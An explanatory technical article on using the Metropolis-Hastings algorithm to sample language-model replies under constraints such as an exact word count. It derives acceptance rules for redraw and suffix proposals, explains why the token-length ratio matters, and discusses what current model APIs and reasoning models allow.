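# Sampling from black-box language models under constraints with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, with length control as the example

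## What does it mean to sample a model's replies under a constraint?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random, so the same prompt can produce many different replies. Constrained sampling means drawing these replies while requiring or favouring a property the user has chosen, such as a length of exactly 50 words. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which comes from statistical physics, is a general method for doing this. At each step, it proposes a new reply and either moves to it or keeps the current one. The chance of moving depends on how likely the model is to write each reply and how well each reply meets the constraint. Over many steps, replies appear in the proportions the user asked for.

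Length is a convenient test case because anyone can count words and models have often missed a requested count. In *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models miss the count because they generate tokens rather than words and write from left to right, so the opening is fixed before the ending exists. To address this, the researchers ran Metropolis-Hastings on top of an unchanged model, with the word count as the constraint.

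The method treats the model as a probability distribution over whole replies. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including a marker that ends the text. Multiplying these probabilities along a reply y to a prompt x gives the probability of the reply as a whole:

P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ|x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

This is the base distribution. Anyone who sends the same prompt a thousand times collects a thousand independent draws from it.

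P also depends on the decoding settings, the best known of which is temperature. A temperature τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024, in *QUEST*, a sampler for machine translation). Changing the temperature therefore changes P and the sampling problem. Some providers fix these settings. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, temperature must be 1.0 and top_p (a cutoff that drops the least likely tokens) must be 0.99, if they are set at all. Models that reason before they answer add a complication, because the probability of the visible reply is a sum over every sequence of hidden reasoning that could have led to it.

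### Levels of access

The choice of sampling method depends on how much of the model the user can see and control. Black-box access is the lowest level, where the user sends a prompt and gets back a complete reply, without access to weights, gradients or token probabilities.

Some interfaces also let the user write the opening of the reply, which the model then continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* describes this feature for earlier Claude models. The newest models no longer support it, and a request with such an opening returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

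An API that also returns token probabilities gives the user more access. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference lists options that return the log probability of each output token and up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. However, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide tells developers to remove these options unless reasoning effort is "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. Even where the options work, they score only the text the model has just generated from the prompt, not text that the user supplies.

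Full access means having the weights, as with the open Llama models. The user can then compute the probability of any text and differentiate through the model.

### Constraints without a gradient

A gradient measures how a number changes when its inputs change slightly. Some constraints are easy to check on a finished text but have no useful gradient. A word count has none because text changes in discrete steps. "Big" can become "large", but nothing lies halfway between them, and the count either stays at 50 or jumps to another whole number. A unit test, which runs a piece of code and reports pass or fail, has the same problem. One missing bracket turns a pass into a fail, and the result doesn't show which character to change. Checking a syllable pattern, such as the 5-7-5 of a haiku, means looking up each word in a pronouncing dictionary and adding the syllable counts, which provides no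 useful gradient either.

Gradient-guided decoding gets around this by temporarily replacing each token with a vector of continuous numbers. It passes the vectors through the model and a scoring function, computes how the score responds to each number, adjusts the numbers, and converts the result back to tokens. Keeping the text likely under the model requires derivatives through the model's layers, and so access to its weights. The scoring function must also be differentiable, so a substitute replaces the real checker. The substitute could be a neural network trained to predict whether a text will pass or, for length, the expected number of tokens, which varies smoothly with the token probabilities. But the substitute's target can be met when the constraint is not. For example, a model that writes 40 words half the time and 60 words the other half has an expected length of 50 words but never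 writes a 50-word reply.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished reply, not a derivative of the constraint, but it changes the model's weights. Gu and colleagues count it among the earlier approaches to length control, along with fine-tuning on length instructions. They object that retraining takes a lot of computation, can damage a model's general abilities, and is impossible when the owner does not release the weights.

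To handle a constraint, Metropolis-Hastings needs only a constraint score f(y), a non-negative number computed from the finished text. The score is higher when the text complies better.

### Hard and soft targets

Before choosing an algorithm one has to say which distribution it should sample from. The strict choice is to keep only the replies that comply and leave their relative frequencies alone:

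π(y|x) = P(y|x) / p if y complies, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the hit probability, the chance that one fresh reply complies. This distribution is the hard target. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) uses it to generate test inputs for software such as the database engine SQLite. Each input must follow a formal grammar, or the program will reject it. The inputs should also vary as the model's own outputs would, because varied inputs reach more of the program's code.

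The soft target admits every reply but weights it by its score:

π(y|x) = f(y) P(y|x) / Z, where Z is the sum of f(y) P(y|x) over all replies

The hard target is the special case in which f is 1 for replies that comply and 0 for the rest. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, call the soft form a tilted distribution and write the score as exp(r), where r is a reward. Faria and colleagues point out that if the score is exp(r/β) instead, the soft target is also the best possible outcome of a common kind of reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model's base distribution. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Faria and colleagues mostly sample from exp(r/β) alone, without the factor P, which is reasonable because their r is a trained measure of translation quality. This would not work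 with a word count, because fifty random words would score as well as fifty sensible ones.

As a toy example, suppose the target length is 50 words and the model has only three possible replies to the prompt. Suppose also that f(y) = 1 / (1 + distance), where distance is the number of words by which the reply is over or under the target.

| Reply | Words | P | f | f × P | Soft target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
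| A | 50 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.375 |
| B | 52 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.100 | 0.375 |
| C | 58 | 0.6 | 1/9 | 0.067 | 0.250 |

The entries under f × P add up to Z = 0.267, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. Replies A and B end up equally likely because the model writes B three times as often as A, but B scores a third as much. The probability of reply C, which the model writes most often, falls from 0.6 to 0.25.

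So even a perfect sampler from this soft target would return a reply of the wrong length five times in eight, because of how the score weights the replies. With a steeper score, f = exp(−distance), reply A's share rises to about 0.71. The hard target gives A all the probability. If the constraint were "50 to 55 words", the hard target would give A 0.25 and B 0.75, the same one-to-three ratio as in the base distribution.

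Z is easy to calculate for three replies, but the sum over all the replies a real model can give is too large to compute. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10³⁵⁰ sequences of 70 tokens, and each would need its own probability and score. Z equals the average score of replies drawn from the model, so one can estimate it, but an estimate of Z does not by itself produce a draw from the target.

We also can't sample from the target one token at a time, as the model does with P. The correct probability of the next token is proportional to the model's probability for that token times the average score of all the replies that could follow from it. For the hard target, this average is the probability that the continuation will be valid, as Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues discuss. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real model. Constrained decoding, a popular shortcut, only blocks tokens that no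 valid ending can follow.

Constrained decoding guarantees that replies comply, but it distorts their distribution. Suppose a model opens with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, and that 1% of the continuations after "Yes" comply, compared with 90% after "No". Then "No" opens 91% of the compliant replies (0.09 out of 0.099). Constrained decoding still opens with "Yes" 90% of the time, because each word has some compliant continuation and so neither is blocked.

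Two simpler methods need only complete replies. Rejection sampling draws replies until one complies, then returns it. This gives an exact draw from the hard target but may take very many attempts. In the SQLite task of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, for example, 2 of 500 outputs from Llama 3.1 8B were valid. Best-of-n draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

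A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next item depends only on the current one. Here the items are replies, and T(y→y') is the probability that the chain moves from y to y' in one step. A distribution π is stationary if, whenever the current reply is distributed according to π, the next one is too. The aim is to build a chain whose stationary distribution is the target, without computing Z.

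The usual way is to impose a stronger condition, detailed balance:

π(y) T(y→y') = π(y') T(y'→y) for every pair of replies

When many chains have replies that already follow the target π, detailed balance means that as many chains move from y to y' at each step as move from y' to y. The share of chains at each reply therefore stays the same, so π is stationary.

To converge to the target from any starting reply, a chain must be irreducible as well as have the target as its stationary distribution. Irreducible means that the chain can get from any reply with positive target probability to any other in a finite number of steps. This can fail in ordinary cases, such as when the hard target is "exactly 50 words" and the proposal adds or deletes a single word. From a 50-word reply, every candidate has 49 or 51 words, so the sampler rejects them all and the chain never leaves its first reply.

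The remaining condition is aperiodicity, which rules out fixed cycles. If two replies are equally probable and the sampler switches between them at every step, the 50-50 distribution is stationary, but a chain that starts at one reply is always at the other after an odd number of steps. Any chance of staying at the current reply breaks this cycle. If a chain is irreducible and aperiodic and the target is its stationary distribution, the distribution of its current reply approaches the target from any starting point.

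The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm builds such a chain from almost any proposal. Let q(y'|y) be the probability that the proposal produces the candidate y' when the current reply is y.

1. Draw a first reply y from the model.
2. Draw a candidate y' from q(y'|y).
3. Compute the acceptance probability α = min(1, R), with R = [f(y') P(y'|x) q(y|y')] / [f(y) P(y|x) q(y'|y)].
4. Move to y' with probability α. Otherwise keep y and record it once more. Return to step 2.

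Z cancels from R because it divides both the numerator and the denominator. The rule gives detailed balance. Suppose R is below 1 for a move from y to y'. Such moves occur at the rate π(y) q(y'|y) R, which equals π(y') q(y|y'). The ratio for the reverse move is 1/R, which is above 1, so the sampler accepts every such candidate and the rate is again π(y') q(y|y'). With a hard target, the first reply must already satisfy the constraint, since f(y) = 0 would make the denominator zero. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generate their first reply with constrained decoding.

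Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues introduced the original version of the rule in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines* (1953). They wanted to calculate the pressure of a dense fluid, which required averaging over the possible arrangements of its particles. Placing the particles at random was useless, because nearly every random arrangement has negligible weight in the average. Instead, they started from a regular lattice and shifted one particle at a time by a small random amount. They kept any shift that lowered the energy, and kept a shift that raised it by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.

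Their first application had a hard constraint. It simulated 224 rigid particles in a two-dimensional square, and because the particles could not overlap, the program undid any move that caused an overlap. Computing one point on the pressure curve took four to five hours on the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos.

In that scheme a shift and its reverse are equally likely, so the q terms cancel. Hastings (1970), in *Monte Carlo sampling methods using Markov chains and their applications*, removed this symmetry requirement by including both proposal probabilities in the ratio. This matters a great deal for text because a model may often turn a long reply into a short one but seldom do the reverse. The method also suits sampling under constraints because, as Hastings noted, a Markov chain can target the conditional distribution directly, whereas simulating freely until a condition holds is unsatisfactory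 when the condition is rare.

Hastings's framework allows other acceptance rules. Barker's 1965 rule accepts a proposed reply with probability R / (1 + R) and also satisfies detailed balance. But when the current and proposed replies are equally probable and the proposal is symmetric, it accepts only half the time, while the Metropolis rule always accepts. Hastings thought the Metropolis rule was probably better for that reason.

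### The rule on three replies

Return to replies A, B and C, and let the proposal pick either of the other two replies with probability 1/2. It is symmetric, so R is just the ratio of the f × P values. From A to C this is 0.067 / 0.100, or 2/3. From C to A it is above 1, so α = 1. The flows are:

- A to C: 0.375 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.125
- C to A: 0.250 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.125

They match, as detailed balance requires. B and C also exchange 0.125 each way, and A and B exchange 0.1875.

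A chain that begins with a fresh reply from the model starts at the base distribution, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. After one step the probabilities are 0.467, 0.400 and 0.133, which overshoots the target of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. After two steps they are 0.344, 0.367 and 0.289, and after three they are 0.385, 0.378 and 0.237, already close to the target. A real model has far more possible replies, and knowing that the chain eventually converges does not tell us how many steps it needs. Metropolis and colleagues warned that their proof did not establish how fast the chain converges, and that the speed depends on the size of the proposed moves. The sampler rejects most moves that are too large, while moves that are too small hardly change the arrangement of particles.

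When coding the algorithm, it is easy to forget to record the old reply again after a rejection. A chain at A or B stays there one time in six, while a chain at C always moves. Dropping the repeats therefore removes visits only to A and B, so the recorded shares approach about 0.357, 0.357 and 0.286, which overrepresents the 58-word reply. Metropolis and colleagues gave the same warning in 1953: leaving out rejected moves would undercount the states where those moves started.

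The acceptance probability of 2/3 depends on the scores of A and C and on their probabilities, 0.1 and 0.6. Any word counter can compute the scores, but a user with black-box access can't see the probabilities.

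## How can the sampler run when the model's probabilities are hidden?

The sampler can run without the hidden probabilities if the model itself writes the candidate. The model's probability P then appears in both the target distribution and the proposal, so it cancels in the acceptance ratio R. The user only has to compute the constraint score and, in one version of the method, count tokens.

### Redrawing the whole reply

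The simplest such proposal sends the original prompt again and takes whatever comes back. A redraw doesn't depend on the current reply, so q(y'|y) is just P(y'|x), and the reverse probability q(y|y') is P(y|x). Putting both into the ratio gives

R = [f(y') P(y'|x) P(y|x)] / [f(y) P(y|x) P(y'|x)] = f(y') / f(y)

and the acceptance probability is min(1, f(y')/f(y)). The model's preferences still shape the result, but they do so through the proposal. The model offers likely replies often and unlikely ones seldom, in the proportions given by P, so the acceptance step only has to add the effect of the score.

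Take replies A (probability 0.1, score 1) and C (probability 0.6, score 1/9) from the toy example. A chain at A receives C as its candidate 60% of the time and accepts it with chance 1/9. A chain at C receives A 10% of the time and always accepts. At the target distribution the flows are:

- A to C: 0.375 × 0.6 × 1/9 = 0.025
- C to A: 0.250 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.025

The other two pairs also balance, with 0.0375 each way between A and B and 0.075 between B and C. So this chain has the same stationary distribution as the earlier one, which picked each of the other two replies with equal probability. It converges more slowly because the model writes A only one time in ten. A's share starts at 0.1, reaches 0.17 after one step and 0.23 after two, and is only 0.36 after ten.

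In practice the procedure is short:

1. Send the prompt, keep the reply as y, and compute f(y).
2. Send the same prompt in a new conversation and call the reply y'.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below f(y')/f(y), replace y with y'.
4. Record y, whether or not it has changed, and return to step 2.

Step 2 has to use a new conversation. If earlier replies are still in the context, the candidate's probability depends on them and is no longer P(y'|x), so the cancellation fails.

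The random number in step 3 should come from ordinary code, because language models are poor random number generators. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B to produce a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability, for 101 probabilities between 0 and 1. With one phrasing of the request, the share of ones was off by 25 percentage points on average. With the best of four phrasings, the average error was about 12 points.

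With a hard target, the chain accepts every compliant redraw and refuses the rest, which makes it rejection sampling with repeats.

### Redrawing only the ending

The suffix proposal keeps the opening of the current reply and has the model rewrite the rest, whereas a redraw discards the whole reply, including any part worth keeping. Faria and colleagues introduced the suffix proposal for QUEST, their translation sampler. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) then used it in QAlign, which steers general-purpose models with a reward model (a network trained to predict which replies people prefer).

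One step goes as follows:

1. Count the tokens in the current reply, n, and pick a position i from 1 to n, each with equal chance.
2. Keep the tokens before position i, delete the others, and let the model continue until it stops. The candidate y' has n' tokens.
3. Accept or reject the candidate.

To find the acceptance probability, write o for the opening that both replies share, e for the old ending and e' for the new one. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of each reply splits into two factors:

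P(y|x) = P(o|x) × P(e|x, o)

P(y'|x) = P(o|x) × P(e'|x, o)

The factor for the opening is the same in both. Dividing the second line by the first leaves only the endings:

P(y'|x) / P(y|x) = P(e'|x, o) / P(e|x, o)

Next come the proposal probabilities. To get from y to y', the sampler must pick position i, with chance 1/n, and the model must then write e'. To get back, the sampler must pick the same position in a reply of n' tokens, and the model must write e:

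forward: (1/n) × P(e'|x, o)

back: (1/n') × P(e|x, o)

R is the ratio of scores, times the ratio of reply probabilities, times the backward proposal over the forward one:

R = [f(y')/f(y)] × [P(e'|x, o) / P(e|x, o)] × [P(e|x, o) / n'] / [P(e'|x, o) / n]

Both endings cancel, and what remains is

α = min(1, [f(y')/f(y)] × n/n')

More than one cut can turn one reply into another. If two replies share their first ten tokens and then differ, any cut from position 1 to position 11 can do it. The acceptance rule balances the probability flow between the two replies for each cut separately, so the total flow balances too. The chain can also reach every reply the model can write, since a cut at position 1 redraws the whole reply.

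The token count should include the end-of-text marker. Otherwise, if the model stops immediately after the cut, the candidate has only i − 1 tokens, and the sampler can't pick position i to reverse the move.

### Why length control needs the length ratio

The factor n/n' comes entirely from the choice of the cut. Each position has a 1/50 chance of being the cut in a 50-token reply but only a 1/58 chance in a 58-token reply, so the chain attempts a given cut more often when the reply is short. The factor corrects for this by making the chain slightly less likely to accept moves to longer replies and slightly more likely to accept moves to shorter ones.

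Suppose replies A and C have 50 and 58 tokens and differ from the first token on, so that only a cut at position 1 connects them. With the length ratio, the flows match:

- A to C: 0.375 × 1/50 × 0.6 × (1/9 × 50/58) = 0.000431
- C to A: 0.250 × 1/58 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.000431

Without the ratio, the flow from A to C rises to 0.000500 while the flow back stays at 0.000431. The chain drifts toward the longer reply until the flows balance again. It settles on a distribution proportional to n × f(y) × P(y|x), so each reply gets extra weight in proportion to its length. In the toy example, with 52 tokens for B, the 58-word reply's share rises from 0.25 to 0.275.

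The distortion grows with the spread of lengths. If the correct target gave equal shares to replies of 40 and 60 tokens, the faulty chain would return them 40% and 60% of the time. The error would occur with any constraint, but a user controlling tone or topic might not care that replies came out somewhat long, whereas in length control the user is trying to set the length. Even an exact word count doesn't remove the problem completely, because among replies of 50 words, the faulty chain too often returns those with words that break into more tokens, such as rare names and technical terms.

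### QUEST's two targets

Whether the probabilities cancel depends on the target as well as on the proposal. Faria and colleagues consider two: their main one, the quality score exp(r/β) alone, and a second that multiplies this by P(y|x). The derivation above applies to the second. Under the first target, P no longer appears in the ratio of target probabilities, so nothing cancels the endings in the proposal:

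R = exp([r(y') − r(y)]/β) × n/n' × P(e|x, o) / P(e'|x, o)

The last factor divides by the probability of the new ending. This target doesn't depend on how likely the model is to write a text, so the acceptance step must cancel out the model's probabilities, which requires knowing them. In the toy example with full redraws, a move from A to B would have an acceptance probability of 1/3 × 0.1/0.3 = 1/9, but a black-box user can't see the 0.1 or the 0.3.

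The first target, however, doesn't require the model's weights. The interface only needs to return the log probability of each token it generates and to continue a given opening. The sampler already has the old ending's probabilities from when the model wrote it, and it receives the new ending's probabilities with the candidate. In a preliminary comparison by Faria and colleagues on English-Russian translation, the two targets gave translations of similar quality, and the first gave slightly more varied ones.

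QUEST was also tested on a reward that depends only on length, a small precursor of length control. A version of GPT-2 trained to summarize Reddit posts wrote summaries for 128 posts. The reward peaked at a length of 7.5 and fell off on both sides along a bell curve. Direct samples from the model mostly missed the high-reward lengths. QUEST's rewards followed the intended distribution more closely than those from direct sampling or from drawing a batch of replies and resampling it by reward. The test supports the algorithm in a case where the intended distribution is known, though with a small model and very short texts.

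QAlign uses the second target, so its acceptance rule needs only rewards and token counts. Faria and Smith chose β by trying values on 128 school mathematics problems until the chain accepted about half of its candidates. This gave β = 1 for a reward model trained on mathematics and β = 0.5 for a general-purpose one. An acceptance rate near one half keeps the chain moving, but β also determines how much the reward counts in the target, so tuning it for speed changes the distribution the sampler draws from. Tuning the steepness of a length score has the same effect.

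Both papers are unclear about what to record after a rejection. In the text of each, the chain correctly repeats the old reply. But QUEST's printed pseudocode adds a reply to the output only when the chain accepts a candidate, and Faria and Smith write that QAlign returns "the set of accepted samples". A programmer who follows either literally drops the repeats, and with redraws this distorts the results more than in the earlier example. C, the worst reply, becomes the most common at 43% of accepted candidates, with B at 39% and A at 17%, whereas the target is 37.5% for A, 37.5% for B and 25% for C.

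### Keeping the base distribution fixed

The cancellation works only if the proposal and the target use the same P. The user doesn't have to know P but must keep it constant throughout the run.

Decoding settings are therefore part of the target. Faria and colleagues generated candidates at a temperature of 0.8, so with their second target the chain samples from the score times the model's distribution at 0.8, not at 1. Suppose each of the three toy replies is a single token and the user lowers the temperature to 0.5. The base probabilities change from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to about 0.02, 0.20 and 0.78. The acceptance rule stays the same, but the target changes to 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5. A top-p cutoff also changes the target, because replies that contain a token below the cutoff have probability zero, whatever their score.

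A user who wants the distribution at temperature 1 can't speed up the chain by proposing at temperature 0.5 unless the interface returns probabilities, because the two versions of P no longer cancel in the acceptance ratio. If the provider fixes the settings, the sampler still works, with P defined by the default settings.

Other settings can change P less visibly. The reasoning effort and model version have to stay the same, so a dated or fixed model name is safer than an alias that the provider may point at a newer model. Anthropic's interface can also pass a declined request to a substitute model, an option its *Create a Message* reference calls fallbacks. This option should stay off because it would mix two base distributions in one chain. The program can instead treat a refusal as a reply with a score of zero. Any limit on reply length has to apply to the whole reply. For example, if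 full redraws stop at 500 tokens, a continuation of a 200-token opening must stop after 300 more.

The suffix rule also needs token counts from the model that writes the text. Claude Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than Claude Haiku 4.5 does, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*. The increase varies with the content, so it doesn't fully cancel from the ratio n/n'.

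The sampler can avoid counting tokens by cutting replies only between words, with an equal chance of cutting at each possible place. The ratio n/n' compares the number of places where the sampler could have cut each reply, so n and n' become counts of the places between words, which any program can find. This works as long as the model's tokens don't run across the cuts. Cutting inside a word is riskier when the interface accepts text rather than token numbers, because the provider may split the fragment into different tokens from those the model originally wrote. The model would then continue from a slightly different opening.

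### What commercial interfaces allow

Redraws work with any interface that returns text. Suffix proposals also require that the user can supply an opening for the model to continue. Faria and Smith note that QAlign could therefore run on closed models through an API, although they tested only open-weight ones.

| Proposal | Target | Ratio R | What the interface must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw | f × P | f(y')/f(y) | Complete replies |
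| Suffix | f × P | f(y')/f(y) × n/n' | Continuation of a given opening |
| Redraw | f alone | f(y')/f(y) × P(y)/P(y') | Token probabilities |
| Suffix | f alone | f(y')/f(y) × n/n' × P(e)/P(e') | Continuation and token probabilities |

Anthropic bans supplied openings on Claude Mythos Preview and all models from Claude 4.6 onward, according to its *Claude API errors* page. Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepts an opening when its thinking mode is off, but Claude Haiku 5.5 rejects one even then. Among the other older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire on November 30, 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to retire on January 22, 2027, according to Anthropic. The same reference lists no "logprobs" parameter, so the two rules that need token probabilities can't be used either.

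Some models still let the sampler supply the opening of a response for them to continue. According to Anthropic's older documentation, an opening that ends in a space causes an error, so the sampler has to cut the text before the space and let the model write the space.

For the newer models, Anthropic suggests moving the partial text into the user's message, with a note that the previous response was interrupted and a request to continue it. This may well produce a good continuation, but it isn't a valid suffix proposal, because the model is answering a different prompt that contains the opening as a quotation. The probability of a given ending under that prompt is not P(e'|x, o), so the ending probabilities no longer cancel in the acceptance ratio, and the user can't see the probabilities in the leftover factor. A chain that ignores this factor still runs and returns plausible replies,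 so the error is hard to notice.

OpenAI once offered continuation through its Completions API, which extends a given text. When the company made GPT-4 generally available, it labelled that API "legacy" and had no plans to release new models for it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002, which had replaced the API's older models.

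OpenAI's token probabilities have become scarcer as well, and not only on GPT-6 models. Developers' reports on the GPT-5 series differ. According to an error message quoted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support log probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer gets them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by setting the reasoning effort to "none", but receives an empty list after also requiring the output to follow a fixed data format. Reasoning may explain the difference, though forum posts are weak evidence of what an interface does in general.

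Users who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can use all four rules, though the serving software may still prevent this. For example, the documentation of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, describes an error that occurs when Qwen models served with llama.cpp are asked to continue a partial reply while thinking is enabled.

### Models that reason before they answer

For a reasoning model, the base distribution is the sum over hidden reasoning mentioned earlier. With z for the reasoning, it reads:

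P(y|x) = Σ P(z|x) × P(y|x, z), summed over z

Nobody can calculate this sum, but redraws don't require it. Each call draws some reasoning and then a reply that follows from it. If the user discards the reasoning, the replies occur with exactly the probabilities P(y|x). The score depends only on the visible text, so the exact acceptance probability is still min(1, f(y')/f(y)). This matters because reasoning is always on in many current models. According to Anthropic, these include Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

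Continuing a visible opening is different, because the opening carries information about the reasoning behind it. Suppose a model silently plans a short answer half the time and a long one half the time. It opens with "Yes" in 90% of the short answers and 10% of the long ones, so 90% of complete replies that open with "Yes" are short. Now suppose the sampler keeps "Yes" and the server runs the reasoning again from the prompt alone before continuing. Half of the new plans are short, so only half of the continuations are short. With reasoning switched off, the share of short continuations could be anything. In both cases the proposal differs from the P(e'|x, o) in the derivation, so the rule with n/n' makes the sampler draw from the wrong distribution.

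Reported token probabilities have the same problem. Xiao and colleagues point out that once a model has reasoned, its token probabilities depend on that particular reasoning. They would give the user P(y|x, z), the probability of the answer y given the prompt x and the reasoning z, but QUEST's first target needs P(y|x), the probability of the answer across all the reasoning the model might have produced.

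With an open-weight model, the user can fix the suffix proposal by treating the reasoning and the reply as one long text. The sampler picks a cut anywhere in this text, the model rewrites everything after it, and n and n' count the tokens of both parts. The score still depends only on the visible reply. The derivation still holds, and the visible replies follow the correct target once the reasoning is dropped. Cutting only within the visible reply also preserves the target if the original reasoning stays in the model's context. But the reasoning would then never change, so the sampler must occasionally redraw the whole text to reach other replies.

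Users usually can't do either with closed reasoning models. Claude Haiku 5.5 returns an empty thinking field by default and at most a summary of its thinking, and it doesn't accept a half-finished reply. For such models, redraws are the proposal that keeps the acceptance rule exact without needing any probabilities.

A redraw ignores the current reply, even if that reply is close to the target length. The sampler could instead show the model its 52-word reply and ask for a version two words shorter. Faria and Smith considered proposals in which the model refines its own text. They noted that when the candidate comes from anything other than the base distribution, the simple rule no longer holds, and the sampler needs two sets of probabilities, one for the model as it writes and one for the model as it revises.

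## What changes to the text should the sampler propose?

Asking the model for a version two words shorter is one way to get a candidate. The sampler could also swap a single word, rewrite the ending or start again from nothing. Four questions help to compare these proposals:

- How much access does the user need, from plain text output up to the model's weights?
- Does the user know the probability of the reverse move, q(y|y'), which the acceptance ratio R requires?
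- Can the chain reach every reply that has a positive target probability?
- How far does one step move the text?

### Editing one word at a time

Early text samplers changed one word per step. *CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) generates fluent sentences that contain given keywords. At each step, the sampler picks a random position and replaces the word there, inserts a word or deletes one, each with probability 1/3. The target is again a constraint score times the sentence's probability under a language model. The researchers trained that model themselves, so they could compute the probability of any sentence.

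For a replacement, the sampler chooses among candidate words in proportion to the target probability of the sentence each would produce. If the new word makes the sentence twice as probable as the old word did, the sampler is also twice as likely to propose the new word as the old one. These two factors cancel, so R is 1 and the sampler accepts every replacement.

Insertion and deletion undo each other. To reverse a deletion, the sampler has to insert the same word again, which it does with some probability g. This gives

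insertion: R = π(y') / [π(y) × g]

deletion: R = π(y') × g / π(y)

With insertions and deletions, the choice of position need not add a length ratio, whereas with the suffix proposal it does. A text of n words has n + 1 gaps where a word could be inserted, and the longer text has n + 1 words that could be deleted, so the chance of picking the right place is 1/(n + 1) in both directions. *BayesPrompt* (2026), which samples questions to fit a given answer, still uses these three edits and chooses positions this way.

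The sampler can turn any sentence into any other by deleting every word and then inserting the new ones in order, but in practice the chain moves slowly. When Miao and colleagues paraphrased questions this way, the sampler accepted all replacements but only 8 to 11% of insertions and 3 to 5% of deletions. At those rates, if it tries the three operations equally often, nearly nine in ten accepted moves are replacements, which don't change the word count. Turning a list of keywords into a fluent sentence took about 150 steps. Chains that started from random words still gave poor results after 100 rounds.

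But the path between two good sentences often runs through bad ones. *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of turning "Paris is located in France" into a question. One way to begin is to delete "is", which leaves "Paris located in France". This is ungrammatical, so the language model gives it a low probability, and it also meets fewer of the constraints. The acceptance probability was 5.93 × 10⁻¹², so the chain would need something like 10¹² steps to make this one move.

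Their remedy is to change several words at once. Moving "is" to the front gives "Is Paris located in France?", which is a good sentence, and the sampler always accepts the move. To find such moves, the program picks a few positions and lists every combination of operations and word categories, such as question words or auxiliary verbs. With two positions and three categories, there are 64 combinations. The program favours combinations that satisfy more constraints, and a language model fills in the words.

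The same barrier arises in length control. Suppose a 58-word reply ends with the clause "which the city council approved in early March". Removing the whole clause leaves a good 50-word reply, but a sampler that deletes one word at a time has to pass through fragments such as "which the city council approved in", and it will reject most of them.

### Filling in masked words

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks Behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis-Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) uses such a model to generate the candidates. The sampler hides one token, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could fill the gap. Because the surrounding text is the same before and after the change, a single pass through the model gives both proposal probabilities,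 the new token's for the forward move and the old token's for the reverse.

The acceptance step gives the chain a definite target. Skipping it and keeping every filled-in token would be simpler, but the model's predictions for different positions can contradict each other. In a two-word example from the paper, the model predicts that the first word matches the second 99% of the time, but that the second word is equally likely to be either of two options, whatever the first one is. The first prediction implies that the words are related and the second implies that they are independent, so no distribution over pairs fits both.

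This takes a lot of computation, though. Scoring a text under their target means hiding each token in turn, so one 50-token candidate takes about 50 passes through the model, and trying a change at every position takes about 2,500.

The sampler also replaces each hidden token with exactly one token, so the user has to fix the number of tokens before the chain starts. If the constraint is "50 to 55 words", the chain cannot reach a reply that satisfies it with a different number of tokens, and the model's probabilities for different lengths don't affect which length is sampled. Goyal and colleagues also hid several tokens at once, which let the chain move faster and gave better samples, but the length stayed fixed. *Mix and Match* (2022) kept the one-token proposal and changed the target, combining several scoring models to control properties of the text.

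### Rewriting the whole text

*A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) lets the text change length by having a language model rewrite all of it at each step. The sampler puts the current text y into a prompt, and the model writes a new version y'. If the model is open, the user can read off the probability of y' given that prompt, which is q(y'|y). To get the reverse probability, q(y|y'), the user puts y' into the prompt in place of y and has the model score y as the output. This takes another pass through the model and an interface that can score text the user supplies.

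On two controlled-generation tasks, the block sampler's outputs met the task goals better than those from single-token proposals, and it sampled from the target distribution more efficiently and accurately. This suggests that a large, well-chosen change to the text can be as useful as many small ones.

### Rewriting the ending under a grammar

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also wanted large steps, but with a grammar as a hard constraint. Their sampler keeps the opening of the current reply, as the suffix proposal does, and writes the new ending with constrained decoding. Every candidate then obeys the grammar, which few ordinary outputs do.

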